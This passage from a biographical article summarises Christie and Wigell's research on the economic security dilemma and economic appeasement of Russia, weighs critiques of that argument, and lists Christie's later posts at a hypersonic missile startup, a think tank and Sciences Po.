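At FIIA, Christie worked with Mikael Wigell, who led the institute's research on geoeconomics. Their main joint article, *The Economic Security Dilemma* (2024), is about how to deal with a trading partner that may turn hostile, a problem from Christie's work on Russian gas. It applies ideas from military strategy to economic policy, chiefly the security dilemma. In a security dilemma, a state arms itself for protection, its rival arms too because it cannot be sure the weapons are only for defence, and neither ends up safer than before.

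Economic precautions can have the same effect. A country that stockpiles an exceptionally large amount of oil may only want to survive an embargo, but a rival may conclude that the country is preparing for war.

In their account, how dangerous this becomes depends on what is at stake. If a state fears being cut off from food, energy or the exports that pay for them, it may fight to secure its supplies. They cite Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, examples they take from the political scientist Dale Copeland. War is much less likely if advanced technology is at stake, because no country starves for lack of the best computer chips, and most states have lagged technologically for long periods without becoming aggressive.

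A rival cannot know where the restrictions will stop. China, faced with American export controls on technology, may suspect that the United States will restrict the rest of its economy next. Christie and Wigell therefore saw sense in Washington's promise of a "floor" under relations with Beijing, and in the distinction between "de-risking", which reduces selected dependencies, and "decoupling", which cuts economic ties much more broadly.

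They also pointed out that economic contests are more lopsided than arms races. A country can answer new fighter aircraft with its own, but if its steel is hit with a tariff, a tariff on steel it does not import is little use, so it has to target other goods for which the other country depends on it. Such measures are also hard to undo. The tariffs that the United States put on Chinese goods in 2018 were still in place three years into the next presidency.

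### Was it appeasement?

Christie and Wigell thought Europe had made the opposite mistake with Russia by doing too little to protect itself. They called this economic appeasement, meaning that a state skimps on protection to save money and then pays more when the conflict comes anyway.

Russia had kept its budget tight and replaced some imports while it rearmed. Western European governments took no serious steps to prepare for a full cutoff of Russian energy, and Germany went ahead with a second Nord Stream pipeline after the annexation of Crimea. Between September 2021 and January 2023, EU governments set aside €540 billion and Britain €103 billion to shield consumers and firms from the energy crisis, about double those countries' yearly defence budgets.

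The paper found the same reluctance in the sanctions that Western governments threatened before the invasion. These governments had already ruled out fighting for Ukraine, and then signalled that they would also spare Russia's energy exports and would not cut its banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, they agreed to remove major Russian banks from SWIFT and to freeze the reserves of Russia's central bank. Canada had first proposed the freeze on the day of the invasion. The freeze evidently surprised Moscow, whose central bank had reduced its exposure to the United States in earlier years but increased its exposure to Germany. The West therefore had powerful sanctions available but adopted them too late to deter the invasion.

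Christie had already argued along these lines in a FIIA comment of 5 January 2022, in which he urged governments to give Russia a starker choice: "it's either business as usual or decoupling". In his 2016 article he had judged the earlier sanctions partly by how little they cost the EU, but by 2022 he thought it was a mistake to look for cheap sanctions.

The case for trading with Russia rested on a respectable theory that trade makes countries safer. The word "appeasement" misses this, because it suggests that the danger was plain and that governments flinched. East Asia Forum's *Getting economic and national security policy right* (2019) gives the general case, without discussing Russia: a strong economy with close ties to others makes a country secure, and entangling economics with security can damage both. On this view, Russia had a reason to keep the peace because it had customers to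 lose. The invasion is strong evidence against the theory. *Conditional openness, contingent security and wicked trade-offs* (2026), from the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, describes the belief that interdependence brings stability as the basis of Europe's economic model for decades, and adds that it no longer holds consistently.

Fabian Zuleeg, the head of that think tank, raises a harder objection, though he was not replying to Christie and Wigell. His paper *Economic security dilemmas differ from traditional security threats* (2026) doubts that economic and military threats are alike. An invasion crosses a visible line, but a country that subsidises its industry may only want growth at home and still leave others dangerously dependent on it. Protective measures usually hurt the country that takes them, so a rival may doubt that it will act. Somebody also has to decide when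 to act. If Zuleeg is right, Europe needed more than resolve in January 2022, because Moscow might not have believed even a firmly worded threat of near-total decoupling from 27 governments with very different gas bills.

Christie and Wigell partly concede this. They leave open whether such a threat would have made Moscow hesitate, and they say economic threats are weak when everyone knows they are a substitute for a military response. The EU's economy kept growing in 2022, so Europe had probably overestimated the cost of a break with Russia. But Russia's economy shrank by only about 2% that year, so the threat of a break was also less frightening than it sounds. Much of the €643 billion passed from European governments to European households and firms, so the sum overstates what Europe as a whole lost.

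They also do not explain why a standing threat to stop buying Russia's main exports would have been safe, given their own theory that a great power may lash out if it fears for its economic survival. Their case for more ordinary precautions is much stronger. Europe could have stored more gas and found other suppliers with little risk of alarming anyone, and it would have been better off in 2022 whether or not these steps changed Russia's plans.

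Christie and Wigell also complain in the article that the West has no economic counterpart to NATO. The nearest thing to a shared burden is the International Energy Agency's rule that members hold oil stocks worth at least 90 days of net imports. Gas posed deeper problems, and no alliance stopped Germany from building pipelines that made it easier for Russia to attack the countries they bypassed. In 2009 Christie had called for an EU rule against such energy projects, but in this article he and Wigell say only that policies could fill the gap. Zuleeg has doubts about the military comparison, but he also thinks that only common European action will work.

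### Missiles, a think tank and teaching

The pair returned to the subject in *The geoeconomic security dilemma* (2025), an article for the London School of Economics' blog on European politics. FIIA lists Christie as a senior research fellow in its record of that article, but now says in its record of *The Economic Security Dilemma* that he no longer works there. It gives no date, though he probably left in 2025 or 2026.

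He was also political affairs director of Hypersonica, a company with offices in Munich and London that is developing missiles able to fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The College of Europe lists this among his previous positions but gives no dates. The company was founded in December 2023, according to European Spaceflight's *Hypersonic Systems Startup Emerges from Stealth with Series A and Test Launch*, so he cannot have started earlier. On 3 February 2026 Hypersonica launched a prototype without a warhead from Norway. The company said the prototype reached six times the speed of sound and flew 300 kilometres, the German news agency dpa reported in *Munich startup tests hypersonic missile*. A week later the company announced €23.3 million from private investors. Christie had said in 2022 that European defence technology lacked this kind of funding. Hypersonica hopes to offer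 a shorter-range weapon from 2027 and a full hypersonic glide vehicle by 2029.

In 2026 the College of Europe listed Christie as managing director for north-west Europe at the Economic Security Forum. Wigell founded and runs this think tank and advisory business, according to the College of Europe's profile *Mikael Wigell*. Its head office is in Helsinki, according to *Antti Viktor Rauhala*, the Warsaw Security Forum's profile of the think tank's chief operations officer. Christie is also editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Geoeconomics*. He is an adjunct professor of defence economics, the subject NATO hired him for in 2014, at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. The College of Europe calls him "Prof. Christie" in its profile of him but does not state his role at the College.
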